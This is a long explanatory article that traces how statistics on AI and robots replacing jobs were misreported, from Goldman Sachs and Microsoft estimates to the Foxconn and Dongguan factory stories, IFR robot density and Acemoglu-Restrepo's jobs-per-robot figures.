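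BusinessBecause's *Goldman Sachs Report Predicts Generative AI Could Replace 300 Million Jobs* placed all 300 million in the US and Europe. The United States and the European Union together have roughly 360 million people in work, so this would be most of the jobs there. The same article said that AI would replace the workload of 25–50% of exposed jobs, but Goldman's economists had written that AI could replace 25–50% of the workload in most exposed occupations. The article applied the percentage to the number of jobs instead of the work within each job.

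A chart in Goldman's own report contains a similar mix-up. It shows Goldman's 25% beside Frey and Osborne's 47%, as if both were shares of full-time equivalent employment. The 47% includes every worker in a high-risk occupation, so the two figures are not comparable.

### Microsoft: the 40 jobs that AI will replace

*Working with AI* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, ranked occupations by how much their work overlaps with what people ask Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to help with. But it became known for a list of 40 jobs that AI would supposedly replace.

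They matched conversations to the work activities in O\*NET and gave each occupation an "AI applicability score". In simplified form, with the importance weights adding up to 1, the score is

$$a = \sum_j w_j \, c_j \, s_j$$

The sum covers only activities that make up at least 0.05% of conversations. Here *w* is the importance of activity *j* to the occupation, *c* is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, and *s* is the share in which its help covered at least a moderate part of the activity.

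The researchers calculated the score once for what users wanted to do and once for what Copilot did, then averaged the two. For example, when someone asks how to fix a dripping tap, the user's goal is a repair, which is part of a plumber's job, but Copilot explains how to do it, which is part of a teacher's job.

Suppose an occupation has two equally important activities. Copilot completes the task in 80% of conversations about one of them, with at least moderate scope in 60%. Hardly anyone asks about the other, so the score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. This doesn't mean that AI could replace 24% of these workers or that it does 24% of their work, because many of the conversations may come from people in other occupations, and the formula leaves out wages, employers' plans and the number of workers needed.

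The number 40 isn't evidence of replacement either, because any ranking of hundreds of occupations has a top 40, even if all the scores are low. The researchers later clarified that the score shows where AI might change how people work, and that they had not found any occupation that AI could do entirely.

The score can also understate what AI can do. It covers consumer chats, so it leaves out AI software that companies build into their own systems, and agents that now complete long tasks without anyone chatting to them.

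### The Iceberg Index: 11.7% of wages

The 11.7% figure in *The Iceberg Index* (2025), a study linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a share of US wage value. Headlines reported it as the share of workers AI could already replace.

The index breaks each occupation into skills and counts a skill as automatable if there are tools that language models can use to perform the relevant tasks. It then weights the results by wages and employment. It is intended to measure technical capability before adoption, and to be read alongside statistics on what has happened to jobs.

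The percentage of wages exposed to AI can differ from the percentage of workers exposed. For example, a firm might employ ten lawyers on $120,000 a year each and 90 care assistants on $40,000 each, for a total wage bill of $4.8 million. If AI can do half of the lawyers' tasks and none of the care assistants', the exposed work is worth $600,000, or 12.5% of wages. But only 10% of the staff do any exposed work, and AI can't do anyone's whole job. The index would be 12.5% whether the firm dismissed five lawyers, took on more cases or did nothing.

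Estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI also depend heavily on the threshold researchers use to count a job as exposed. Published estimates range from 5% to 60%, according to the Direction générale du Trésor (2026), the economics department of the French finance ministry.

### Dario Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explicitly forecast job losses in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

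Amodei's forecast was a personal judgement rather than a research finding, and there is no sample or calculation behind the "half" for anyone to check. His early access to new models is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but his company also sells them, which is a reason for caution.

The ranges began to disappear the same day. Morris (2025), in the summary of a Fortune article, wrote that the cuts could come "within five years" and that unemployment could rise "as high as 20%". Both statements fit the interview, but they keep only the later date and the higher rate. Dropping "entry-level" as well makes the forecast cover many more workers.

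In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) called this a rebuttal of Amodei's warnings. McCrory's argument rebuts the claim that the losses have already happened, which is how some people repeat Amodei's forecast. But Amodei repeated the warning in January 2026, and the forecast could still prove right, because only its earliest date has passed and its five-year period runs until May 2030.

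### The payroll study and its 19% gap

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known attempt to measure what has happened to employment. The three Stanford economists first released the working paper in August 2025 and revised it a year later. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. Their main sample includes only firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and it covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

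The economists assigned each worker an occupation based on job title, and each occupation an exposure score. The main scores come from an earlier study in which GPT-4 rated how much language models could help with each task. The economists then sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and compared how employment had changed since November 2022 for workers of different ages in each group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the three least exposed groups it rose by about 10%. The headline figure compares these two results:

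$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as their employment in other occupations. The economists found no comparable gap for experienced workers.

A gap of this kind is a poor measure of how many jobs have been lost. In each hypothetical case below, both groups start with 1,000 young workers.

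| Case | Exposed jobs at the end | Less exposed jobs at the end | Gap | Change in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 1,000 | 19% | −190 |
| B | 890 | 1,100 | 19% | −110 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,235 | 19% | 0 |
| D | 1,100 | 1,358 | 19% | +100 |

"19% of jobs lost" describes only case A. The study's growth rates match case B, where exposed jobs fell by 11%. Growth in young people's employment in other jobs offset most of that fall. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. This age group makes up less than a tenth of the workers studied. Employment at all ages rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

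Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the 11% gap arose because employers hired fewer newcomers, not because they dismissed 11% of their young staff. Young workers in highly exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as among young workers with little exposure. The fall in hiring is still a loss for graduates who can't get a first job.

Articles that repeat these figures can easily leave out the comparison. On the French-language developer site Developpez.com, the headline of *L'IA touche particulièrement les postes de débutants* correctly reports a 19% fall relative to less exposed occupations, but the summary says that employment in entry-level posts has fallen 19%. Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, similarly reported the 13% relative decline in the paper's 2025 version as "a 13 percent decline in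 employment".

The successive headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19% also don't form a single trend, because they weren't all calculated the same way. The first two came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, while the 19% is a simple comparison without a model. The same comparison gave a gap of 15% in the July 2025 data, so the gap has widened by four percentage points, not six.

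### Is AI the cause of the gap?

The economists don't claim to have shown that it is. Their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), calls the results descriptive patterns and lists several reasons for caution.

Economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and can slow hiring in some industries more than others. To test this explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap for the youngest workers hardly changed. A similar adjustment for remote work reduced it slightly.

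| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education makes much more difference, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points are no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Education may matter this much because employers cut back on young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or because AI is good at what universities teach and so affects graduates' jobs most. In the second case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the economists want to measure. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

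Some differences between exposed and less exposed occupations appeared before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample overrepresents large firms and highly exposed occupations compared with the US economy as a whole.

The best evidence that AI played a role comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people mostly hand tasks over to its chatbot, Claude, or mostly work on them with it. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where users tended to hand tasks over, but the economists found no similar pattern where users tended to work with Claude. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that difference. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

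The study provides decent evidence that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but not that it has done so by 19%. The true effect could also be larger than the adjusted figures, because errors in the exposure scores would put some affected occupations in the wrong group and make the difference between groups look smaller.

### France and Canada

A French study found a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, the Banque de France, reported on 8 October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

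One day later, two French headlines said something quite different. Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, wrote that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Delacroix (2026), in *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés*, wrote that AI was "stealing" 75,000 jobs a year, and narrowed the group affected from young people to young graduates. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* more cautiously reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people.

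The careful version of the claim is about hiring, which can fall without reducing the number of jobs. For example, a company with 100 young employees might lose 20 and hire 20 in one year, then lose 12 and hire 12 the next. Its hiring has fallen by 40%, but it still has 100 young employees. Bergeaud and colleagues found this combination of fewer hires and fewer departures, and concluded that there was no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Even if no jobs have disappeared, the finding is bad news for young people looking for a first job, because there are fewer openings.

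Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) moved further from the study. Its headline says that AI is replacing employees who work from home, but the description underneath cites a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs. That figure measures a drop in hiring, not the replacement of existing employees.

Employers in Canada also hired fewer young people, but Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI as well. A weak economy could explain the fall in both kinds of jobs, but AI could still have reduced hiring further in the more exposed ones.

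The Canadian result shows why a fall in youth employment is poor evidence about AI unless researchers also check employment in jobs that AI can't do. It doesn't refute the American result, because AI may have spread at different speeds in the two countries and their economies have had different slowdowns. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports in a policy brief that other researchers have found similar declines since 2022 in the hiring of young workers for AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

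### Counts of layoffs "due to AI"

Some job-loss figures are totals of layoffs that employers have blamed on AI. The best-known American count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, sorts announced job cuts by the reason the employer gives. Such counts record companies' stated reasons, and nobody checks whether software now does the work of the people who left.

Companies have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. An employer that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. The Direction générale du Trésor notes that AI is sometimes a cover for other reasons, and that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT. Other employers may keep quiet about AI to avoid angering staff or the public. "Due to AI" is also ambiguous, because a company may cut staff to pay for computer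 chips, without AI taking over their tasks.

Even if every employer were honest, the count would be misleading because it leaves out jobs that disappear without a layoff. Suppose a bank's new software can do the work of ten clerks. Fifteen clerks leave during the year for their own reasons, and the bank hires five replacements. AI has eliminated ten jobs, but the bank adds nothing to the count because it laid nobody off. The count can also include layoffs that AI didn't cause. If a software company dismisses 200 people because it lost its largest customer, but calls this a reorganisation around AI, the count rises by 200.

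The payroll study suggests that cases like the bank's matter most for young Americans, since the gap it found arose from reduced hiring. Layoffs may still play some part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study with suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed university graduates in California. This evidence is more useful than a tally of announcements because it compares exposed workers with others and doesn't rely on the employer's explanation.

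## Were the reports about robots in Chinese factories right?

In the most famous story about robots replacing factory workers, the reason for the job cuts came from the head of a local government's publicity department, whereas employers give their own reasons in the layoff counts. In May 2016, the official credited robots with cutting 60,000 people from the workforce of a Foxconn factory in eastern China. A year earlier, an article about one polishing workshop in southern China had started a story that a factory had replaced 90% of its staff with robots. Until 2026, the usual statistic for comparing countries showed China well ahead of the United States in robots per worker.

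Chinese factories were automating quickly in these years, and some workers lost their jobs because of it. But the only source for the 60,000 figure is the official's statement. Later writers mistook the polishing workshop for a whole company, and the ranking was based on only about a third of China's manufacturing workforce.

### Foxconn's 60,000 workers

Foxconn is a Taiwanese company that makes electronics for Apple, Samsung and others. One of its large factories is in Kunshan, a manufacturing centre near Shanghai. On 22 May 2016, Zuo's *Rise of the robots* in the *South China Morning Post* reported that Kunshan was replacing people with robots. The widely repeated figure came from Xu Yulian, head of the Kunshan government's publicity department, who said that the Foxconn factory had gone from 110,000 employees to 50,000 "thanks to the introduction of robots". Constellation Research's *Foxconn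 Sheds 60,000 Workers with Robots* also quotes Xu's next sentence, that the factory had "tasted success in reduction of labour costs". Xu's remark gives no dates, so it is unclear how long the reduction took.

Xu made one claim about how many people worked at the factory and another about why the number had fallen. Most repeats combined the two. BBC's *Foxconn replaces '60,000 factory workers with robots'* was fairly careful, with quotation marks in the headline and "reportedly" in the first sentence. Fortune (2016), citing the BBC and the *Post*, wrote that Foxconn had cut 60,000 jobs and was replacing them with robots. Computing's *Did Google help Foxconn replace 60,000 staff with robots?* called the official "Foxconn's Xu Yulian", which made an outsider's claim look like an admission by the company. Circuits Assembly raised the number of replaced workers to "as many as 70,000", although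 the two headcounts it gave differ by 60,000.

Some retellings also changed what happened to the workers. Truthdig's *Robots Take Over for 60,000 Fired Foxconn Factory Workers* described them as fired, a word Xu did not use. CHISE's *Hon Hai*, an old copy of Wikipedia's text on the company, cites the BBC as reporting that Foxconn "fired 60,000 employees" and adds that Foxconn "confirmed those claims". Foxconn had confirmed to the BBC that it was automating many manufacturing tasks, but it denied that this meant long-term job losses and said it expected to keep a large workforce in China.

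Foxconn soon went further. According to Adam Minter's June 2016 column for IndustryWeek, a spokesperson denied to Chinese reporters that there had been any layoffs at all, let alone layoffs caused by robots. Minter called the story "mostly false" and blamed "overly enthusiastic bureaucrats". The technology site Futurism then published an article calling the reports false, but left its original story, *Apple Supplier Just Cut 60,000 Jobs. Replaces Factory Workers With Robots*, online. The later article relied on a Bloomberg column with the same subsidy figures as Minter's, so it isn't independent support for the denial.

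The denial is also compatible with Xu's headcounts, since Foxconn may not have replaced people who left. If 5% of the workers left each month and it hired nobody, a staff of 110,000 would fall to 50,000 in a little over 15 months. The 5% is an invented rate, but turnover on the assembly lines does seem to have been high. Dan Panzica, a former Foxconn vice-president turned industry analyst, told Motherboard that many operators were temporary, among them 17- and 18-year-olds who worked for a semester and went back to school. Foxconn also moved work between its sites, and Panzica described Kunshan as the fourth most expensive area in China for labour. He doubted that there had been a layoff, then clarified that Foxconn did lay people off when projects ended, but there was "no way" it would lay off 60,000 operators.

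Local officials had given another explanation for the drop in Foxconn's workforce, which Circuits Assembly reported and the BBC left out. Kunshan's laptop production had fallen from a peak of 120 million a year to about 50 million. That is a 58% fall, close to the 55% fall in Xu's figures for Foxconn. If the factory's work had shrunk in line with the town's laptop industry, lost orders could explain the whole drop without any robots. But Kunshan had also made about 20 million smartphones in the past year, which replaced some of the lost work, and none of these reports gives the share of laptops in Foxconn's production, so the similarity between the two percentages is at best suggestive.

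Foxconn had earlier attributed planned job cuts to slower revenue growth and rising wages, according to a Reuters report relayed in MacRumors' *Foxconn to Cut Workforce as Apple Expected to Announce Record-Breaking iPhone Sales* (2015). Rising wages are also a reason to buy robots, so this explanation doesn't rule out automation as a cause.

Xu had an obvious reason to favour the robot explanation. An explosion in Kunshan had killed 146 people in 2014, and the town was trying to remake its image. Its growth had slowed to 3%, and Taiwanese companies like Foxconn produced 60% of its output, according to PACE Today. A publicity department would rather attribute 60,000 job losses to modernisation than to falling demand for laptops. Other local governments had a similar interest, since Minter counted 77 that had introduced policies to promote robotics that year.

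Foxconn's interests are less clear. After scandals over worker suicides and poor conditions, it had good reason to deny mass layoffs, but its chairman, Terry Gou, willingly promoted automation. China Daily's *Foxconn replaces 60,000 workers with robots* (2016) repeated Xu's figures and reported that Gou told a summit on 25 May he expected robots to take over 47% of assembly work within a decade. The article gives no basis for the 47%, which may match Frey and Osborne's number by chance. Gou also said that one Foxconn factory already ran without lights, but stressed that the company would not cut all of its 1 million employees.

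The *Post*'s headline described this as a turn to "artificial intelligence". The publicity department also described the 4 billion yuan that 35 Taiwanese companies, including Foxconn, had spent in a year as spending on artificial intelligence. Panzica described something much simpler, a workstation that combined a few people's routine jobs and that an operator still loaded and unloaded.

None of these reports cites payroll records or any other independent count of the staff in Kunshan. Xu's headcounts may still be roughly right, because a local government would know a lot about a factory of that size and had little reason to invent job losses. Xu's claim that robots were responsible for the losses has much weaker support. Minter's verdict of "mostly false" goes too far, since it relies on the company's word that there were no layoffs, and Xu had not claimed that there were any.

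### One polishing process in Dongguan

Anyone can compare repeats of the second story with its primary source. *First unmanned factory takes shape in Dongguan City*, published on 15 July 2015 by People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, described a workshop of Changying Precision Technology, a maker of mobile-phone parts. Sixty robot arms on ten production lines polished the parts day and night, and three workers on each line checked and monitored the work.

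A few months earlier, according to the article, "it required 650 workers to finish this process". Now there were 60, and the general manager, Luo Weiqiang, expected the number to fall to 20. The share of defective products had dropped from over 25% to under 5%, and production capacity had risen from more than 8,000 pieces per person per month to 21,000.

"This process" was polishing, one step in making the parts. Seven weeks later Changying advertised for graduate trainees in 长盈精密's *诚聘储备干部* (2015). The notice said the company had more than 16,000 staff at three manufacturing bases, and mentioned the wide media coverage of its unmanned workshop. The company was hiring 200 graduates, 35 of them for automation and robotics. The 590 people no longer needed for polishing were less than 4% of its staff, and People's Daily did not report whether they had left the company or moved to other work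 there.

The claim grew in steps. On 27 July 2015 the Indian newspaper Business Standard still described 650 workers as finishing "this process". Three days later Forrest (2015), in *Chinese factory replaces 90% of humans with robots, production soars*, wrote that there had been "650 employees at the factory". By February 2017 the claim covered the whole company. Javelosa and Houser's *This company replaced 90% of its workforce with machines. Here's what happened*, which the World Economic Forum republished from Futurism, stated that "only 60 people are still employed by the company". It also changed the number of workers monitoring the machines from three on each line to three in total, and described the factory as making whole phones instead of parts.

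The output figure changed by way of the ratio mistake listed among the common mutations at the start:

$$\frac{21{,}000}{8{,}000} = 2.625$$

The new output per person was 262.5% of the old, an increase of 162.5%, as Forrest correctly calculated. But IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, had reported in 2015 that production increased by "over 250 percent", and this became the more common version. NextShark's *Chinese Factory Replaces 90% Of Its Workers With Robots, Productivity Increases 250%* printed the wrong percentage beside the output figures that disprove it, 8,000 and 21,000. It also said the factory had laid off almost everyone in favour of "artificial intelligence".

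*Chinese factory replaces 90% of human workers with robots* (Andrei, 2017) also dropped "per person" from the production figure, reporting a 250% rise in total production. It credited the story to a site called Monetary Watch instead of People's Daily. Andrei gave no date for the event, and Javelosa and Houser wrote that it had happened "recently", so readers in February 2017 received a July 2015 story as news.

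The last version, Protothema's *Chinese company raises profits by 650% after replacing humans with robots*, reuses Andrei's text, which contains no profit figure. The only 650 in the text is the number of employees, which a headline writer presumably turned into a percentage increase in profit.

The 2017 headlines reported one number correctly. They said the defect rate dropped by 80%, which matches a fall from 25% to 5%.

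### Do the Dongguan numbers add up?

The figures were doubtful even before anyone misquoted them. Taken literally, they mean the workshop's output fell by about three-quarters, from 5.2 million pieces a month (650 workers making 8,000 each) to 1.26 million (60 workers making 21,000 each). For output to have risen by 250%, each of the 60 workers would have had to make about 303,000 pieces a month.

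The "per person" figure was probably based on a different group of workers from the 650 and the 60. If the workshop still made 5.2 million pieces, 21,000 per person would mean about 250 workers, which could be right if the company included staff from neighbouring stages of production. But this is a guess, and without knowing how many workers were counted, nobody can say whether total output rose, fell or stayed the same.

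Luo's estimate also leaves part of the fall in the workforce unexplained. Luo said one robot arm could replace six to eight workers, so sixty arms would replace 360 to 480 people, but the workforce fell by 590. Fewer orders, a reorganisation of the work, or other equipment such as the automatic belts on each line could account for the remaining 110 to 230. Luo's ratio is a manager's figure for a single task, so it is poor evidence of how many jobs are lost per robot across an economy.

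The percentage in IEEE Spectrum's article spread more widely than the magazine's doubts about the People's Daily story. The magazine wrote at the time that it was "kind of not sure" it believed the whole story, but did not find it absurd enough to call completely false.

An earlier, smaller mix-up involved the same company under its English name, Everwin. In May 2015, *Robots go it alone at factory with no assembly workers* (Zheng, 2015) reported that the company was building a "zero-labor factory" in Dongguan. The chairman, Chen Qixing, said that 1,000 robots would reduce the number of front-line workers by at least 90%. The company would need to recruit fewer than 200 people instead of more than 2,000. The 90% was therefore a planned reduction, measured against a hypothetical factory without robots. At least some of the "replaced" workers had never been hired, and the city was short of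 more than 100,000 workers.

Eight days later, Assembly's *Chinese Electronics Manufacturer to Build All-Robot Factory* (2015) described a plan to cut "the current workforce of 1,800 to about 200". The 1,800 looks like the difference between Chen's 2,000 and 200, which would make it the number of jobs avoided, not the number of people employed. In July Forrest presented this plan as a similar effort by another firm, misspelling the company's name as "Evenwin". Chen chaired the company in both stories, so one company's project was presented to readers as two examples of a trend.

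Everwin's later headcounts contradict the version in which only 60 people remained. The company had 24,298 employees at the end of 2020 and 29,805 at the end of 2024, according to Stock Analysis' *Shenzhen Everwin Precision Technology Co., Ltd*. Morningstar's *Shenzhen Everwin Precision Technology Co Ltd* now lists 34,315. This growth isn't evidence that robots create jobs, because the company also sells parts for electric vehicles and might have hired even more people without robots.

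### Real job losses behind the stories

A 90% cut on one production step is plausible. *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?*, an article in the *Made in China Journal*, reports field research in which four firms with comparable records from before and after automation had cut their production-line workforce by 67% to 85%. The sample is tiny, and firms that automated heavily may be more likely to have such records, but the figures show that large local cuts did happen.

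Applying one factory's figures to a whole city is riskier. Dongguan planned 1,000 to 1,500 "robot replace human" projects by 2016, and IEEE Spectrum calculated that nearly a million people would lose their jobs if the projects were on Changying's scale. According to *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?*, the city's subsidy plan had displaced 190,000 workers by early 2017. That is about a fifth of IEEE Spectrum's estimate, but nearly twice the city's labour shortage. The article also reports that robots had not yet left large numbers of workers unemployed.

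Sharif and Huang (2019), in *Industrial automation in China's "Workshop of the world"*, found that Dongguan's subsidies had only a minor influence on firms' decisions to automate. Firms did so mainly because competition pushed them to employ fewer people, produce more and improve quality. Some workers lost their jobs, some moved to less skilled ones, and some were trained for better ones. If subsidies mattered so little, some of the 190,000 jobs would probably have disappeared even without the city's plan.

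The best evidence for China as a whole comes from *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024), which followed Chinese households over several years. It measured workers' exposure to robots, which reflects how far industry had adopted them. A rise in exposure of one standard deviation, a typical difference from the average, led to a 7% decline in employment and an 8% decline in hourly earnings. Robots did harm many Chinese workers, even though the two factory stories are poor evidence of it.

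### Did China have more robots per worker than the United States?

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, publishes the figures that most people use to compare robot use across countries. It defines robot density as the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers. For 2023, the IFR reported a density of 470 in China and 295 in the United States.

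Amelia Michael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, used the IFR's own numbers to work out how many workers it had counted. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so

$$\text{workers} = \frac{1{,}760{,}000}{470} \times 10{,}000 \approx 37 \text{ million}$$

The same calculation gives 12.9 million manufacturing employees for the United States, which matches the official employment statistics, and the result for Japan is also close. For China, the result is far too low. The 2023 census of businesses found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed.

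Michael thinks the IFR took its workforce figure from a line in China's statistical yearbook for "urban non-private units", which had 35.8 million manufacturing employees. The category is left over from the planned economy and excludes private and rural companies. Michael could not confirm this without access to the IFR's paid reports. But the IFR's president had spoken of a Chinese manufacturing workforce of around 37 million, so the IFR clearly used a low workforce figure. With 105 million workers, China's robot density for 2023 falls from 470 to 167, well below the American figure.

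On 8 April 2026 the IFR changed its figure for China. Its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* lists China at 166 robots per 10,000 workers for 2024, which ranks 22nd in the world, and the United States at 307, which ranks 8th. The IFR attributed China's position to updated data from the country's statistics bureau. It did not mention the earlier figure of 470 in its announcement or call the change a correction.

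Michael added a note that the new figure of 166 was very similar to the earlier estimate of 167. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two numbers are for different years. The IFR also reported that China's density had risen by 17% in a year, which implies about 142 for 2023. China had around 2 million robots in 2024, so a density of 166 means the IFR now counts about 120 million workers, close to the census total that includes the self-employed.

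| Year | Robots in use | Workers counted | Robots per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 37 million (IFR's old figure) | 470 |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 105 million (employees only) | 167 |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 123 million (with self-employed) | 143 |
| 2024 | 2 million | 120 million (implied by IFR's new figure) | 166 |
| 2024 | 2 million | 105 million (employees only) | 190 |

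The 143 in the third row almost exactly matches the 142 implied by the IFR's growth rate, which is good evidence that the IFR now counts the self-employed, or a very similar group, as workers. Including them may slightly understate China's density in a comparison with the United States, because the American employment figures that Michael matched cover only employees. If only employees were counted, China would have about 190 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, still well below 307.

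The old figures had spread widely by then. Michael links to eight publications that had repeated the IFR's density estimate for China, particularly the claim that China was ahead of the United States. Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese magazine, had used earlier IFR figures to show that China's density was rising faster than any other country's, from 25 in 2013 to 140 in 2018.

The trade publication The Robot Report reported the new ranking on the day of the announcement. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quoted Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, who called the revision "a correction" and said people would have to rethink their view of China as a robot power.

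Mixing the old and new figures can now produce errors in the opposite direction. Someone who compares the 470 for 2023 with the 166 for 2024 could report that China's robot density fell by two-thirds in a year. Comparing Sixth Tone's 140 for 2018 with the implied 142 for 2023 would wrongly suggest that automation barely increased in five years, because the IFR changed the denominator.

The revision did not change the number of robots, and China has far more than any other country. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, and had about 4.5 times as many in use as Japan, which ranked second. China's robot density is also growing faster than America's. If China's density kept rising by 17% a year and America's by 4%, China would overtake the United States in 2030, this time with its private companies included in the count.

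## How many jobs does a robot replace?

Counting a country's robots doesn't show how they affected employment. The manager in Dongguan estimated that one robot arm could replace six to eight workers on a single task. Economists have tried to measure how many fewer people have a job anywhere in an area or country after industry adds one more robot. The usual estimates for the United States are 6.2, 5.6 and 3.3, all from one study by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University.

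Two other numbers with much weaker support often appear beside these. One is a forecast that robots will take up to 20 million factory jobs by 2030. The other is a claim that automation caused 88% of American factory job losses.

### Comparing places with more and fewer robots

The IFR counts robots by industry, not by town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to infer which places the robots affected. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the final version of their study, compares 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. For each zone, they multiplied each industry's growth in robots per thousand workers by that industry's earlier share of local employment, then added the results for all 19 industries to get the zone's exposure to robots.

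Suppose carmakers add ten robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. A zone with 20% of its workers in car factories then has an exposure of two robots per thousand workers, and a zone with 1% has an exposure of 0.1. If employment does worse in zones with higher exposure, robots may be the reason.

But American carmakers might also have bought robots because they were already in trouble. To get around this, the economists used the spread of robots through the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them, since purely American problems should not affect it. They also checked that the exposed zones had not already been following different trends between 1970 and 1990. The result held when they allowed for Chinese imports and when they left out Detroit. Some other shock could still have hit the same industries on both continents,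 though they looked for one and found none that explained the result.

### From percentage points to workers

The study measures changes in the share of people who have a job. Converting them into workers per robot takes one more number, the share of people in work, which was about 60%. A thousand workers then stand for a population of 1,000 / 0.6, or about 1,667. If one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share in work by 0.37 or 0.2 percentage points, the number of workers falls by

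$$1{,}667 \times 0.0037 \approx 6.2 \quad \text{or} \quad 1{,}667 \times 0.0020 \approx 3.3$$

The first result is a local estimate from 2017 and the second a national one from 2020. The study contains several others.

| Version | Period | Area | Fall in share of people in work (points) | Fewer workers per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1990–2007 | Local | 0.37 | 6.2 |
| 2017 | 1990–2007 | National, allowing for trade between zones | 0.34 | 5.6 |
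| 2017 | 1990–2007 | National, also allowing for effects on local services | 0.18 | 3 |
| 2020 | 1990–2007 | Local | 0.39 | about 6 |
| 2020 | 1990–2007 | National | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 1990–2014 | Local | 0.25 | about 4 |
| 2020 | 1990–2014 | National | 0.15 | about 2.3 |

The local figures are larger because they compare one zone with others. If robots make Detroit's cars cheaper, buyers across the country have more money left over, and some of what they spend it on creates jobs in places with few robots. A comparison between Detroit and those places counts their gain as part of Detroit's loss. To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to model trade between zones and make assumptions, for example that robots cut costs by 30%. They advise more caution with the national figures than with the local ones.

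They assume that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. One of the supporting examples in a footnote is a Futurism article, apparently about the Dongguan polishing workshop, though the footnote describes the work as smartphone assembly. The mistake probably matters little, because they also cite engineering studies and found that reasonable changes to the assumption hardly altered the result.

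The total number of lost jobs follows from the same estimates. American industry added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, so the total is 360,000 at three jobs per robot and about 670,000 at 5.6. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) gave this range in a column about their working paper, *Robots and jobs*. The total in the paper's final version is 400,000.

The estimates for 1990–2014 get much less attention, although they cover more years and more robots. They imply a national loss of about 420,000 jobs for 180,000 robots. The economists suggest that wages in the affected zones kept adjusting, which may have brought some of the jobs back.

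"Replace" is also a misleading word for any of these results. In one of the local estimates, manufacturing accounted for 0.16 points of the 0.45-point fall in the share of people in work. Most of the other losses were in work such as construction, shops and personal services, because people had less money to spend after factory jobs disappeared. On those proportions, about two of the six lost jobs would be in manufacturing.

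### Which number the press chose

Miller (2017) covered the working paper for the *New York Times* in *Evidence that robots are winning the race for American jobs*. Miller wrote in the second paragraph that "up to six workers lost their jobs" for every robot per thousand workers, and gave the national figure of three much further down. Miller also described the 670,000 as manufacturing jobs, but the total covers jobs of every kind.

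A day later, Fortune stated in the headline of *Robots in the Workforce* (2017) that each robot "costs 6 jobs". The article specified that this figure applied within a commuting zone, but it combined the local figure for jobs with the national one for wages. Even the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which had issued the working paper, confused the two levels. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017) gave the national figure of 5.6 as the average effect of one new robot "in a local labor market".

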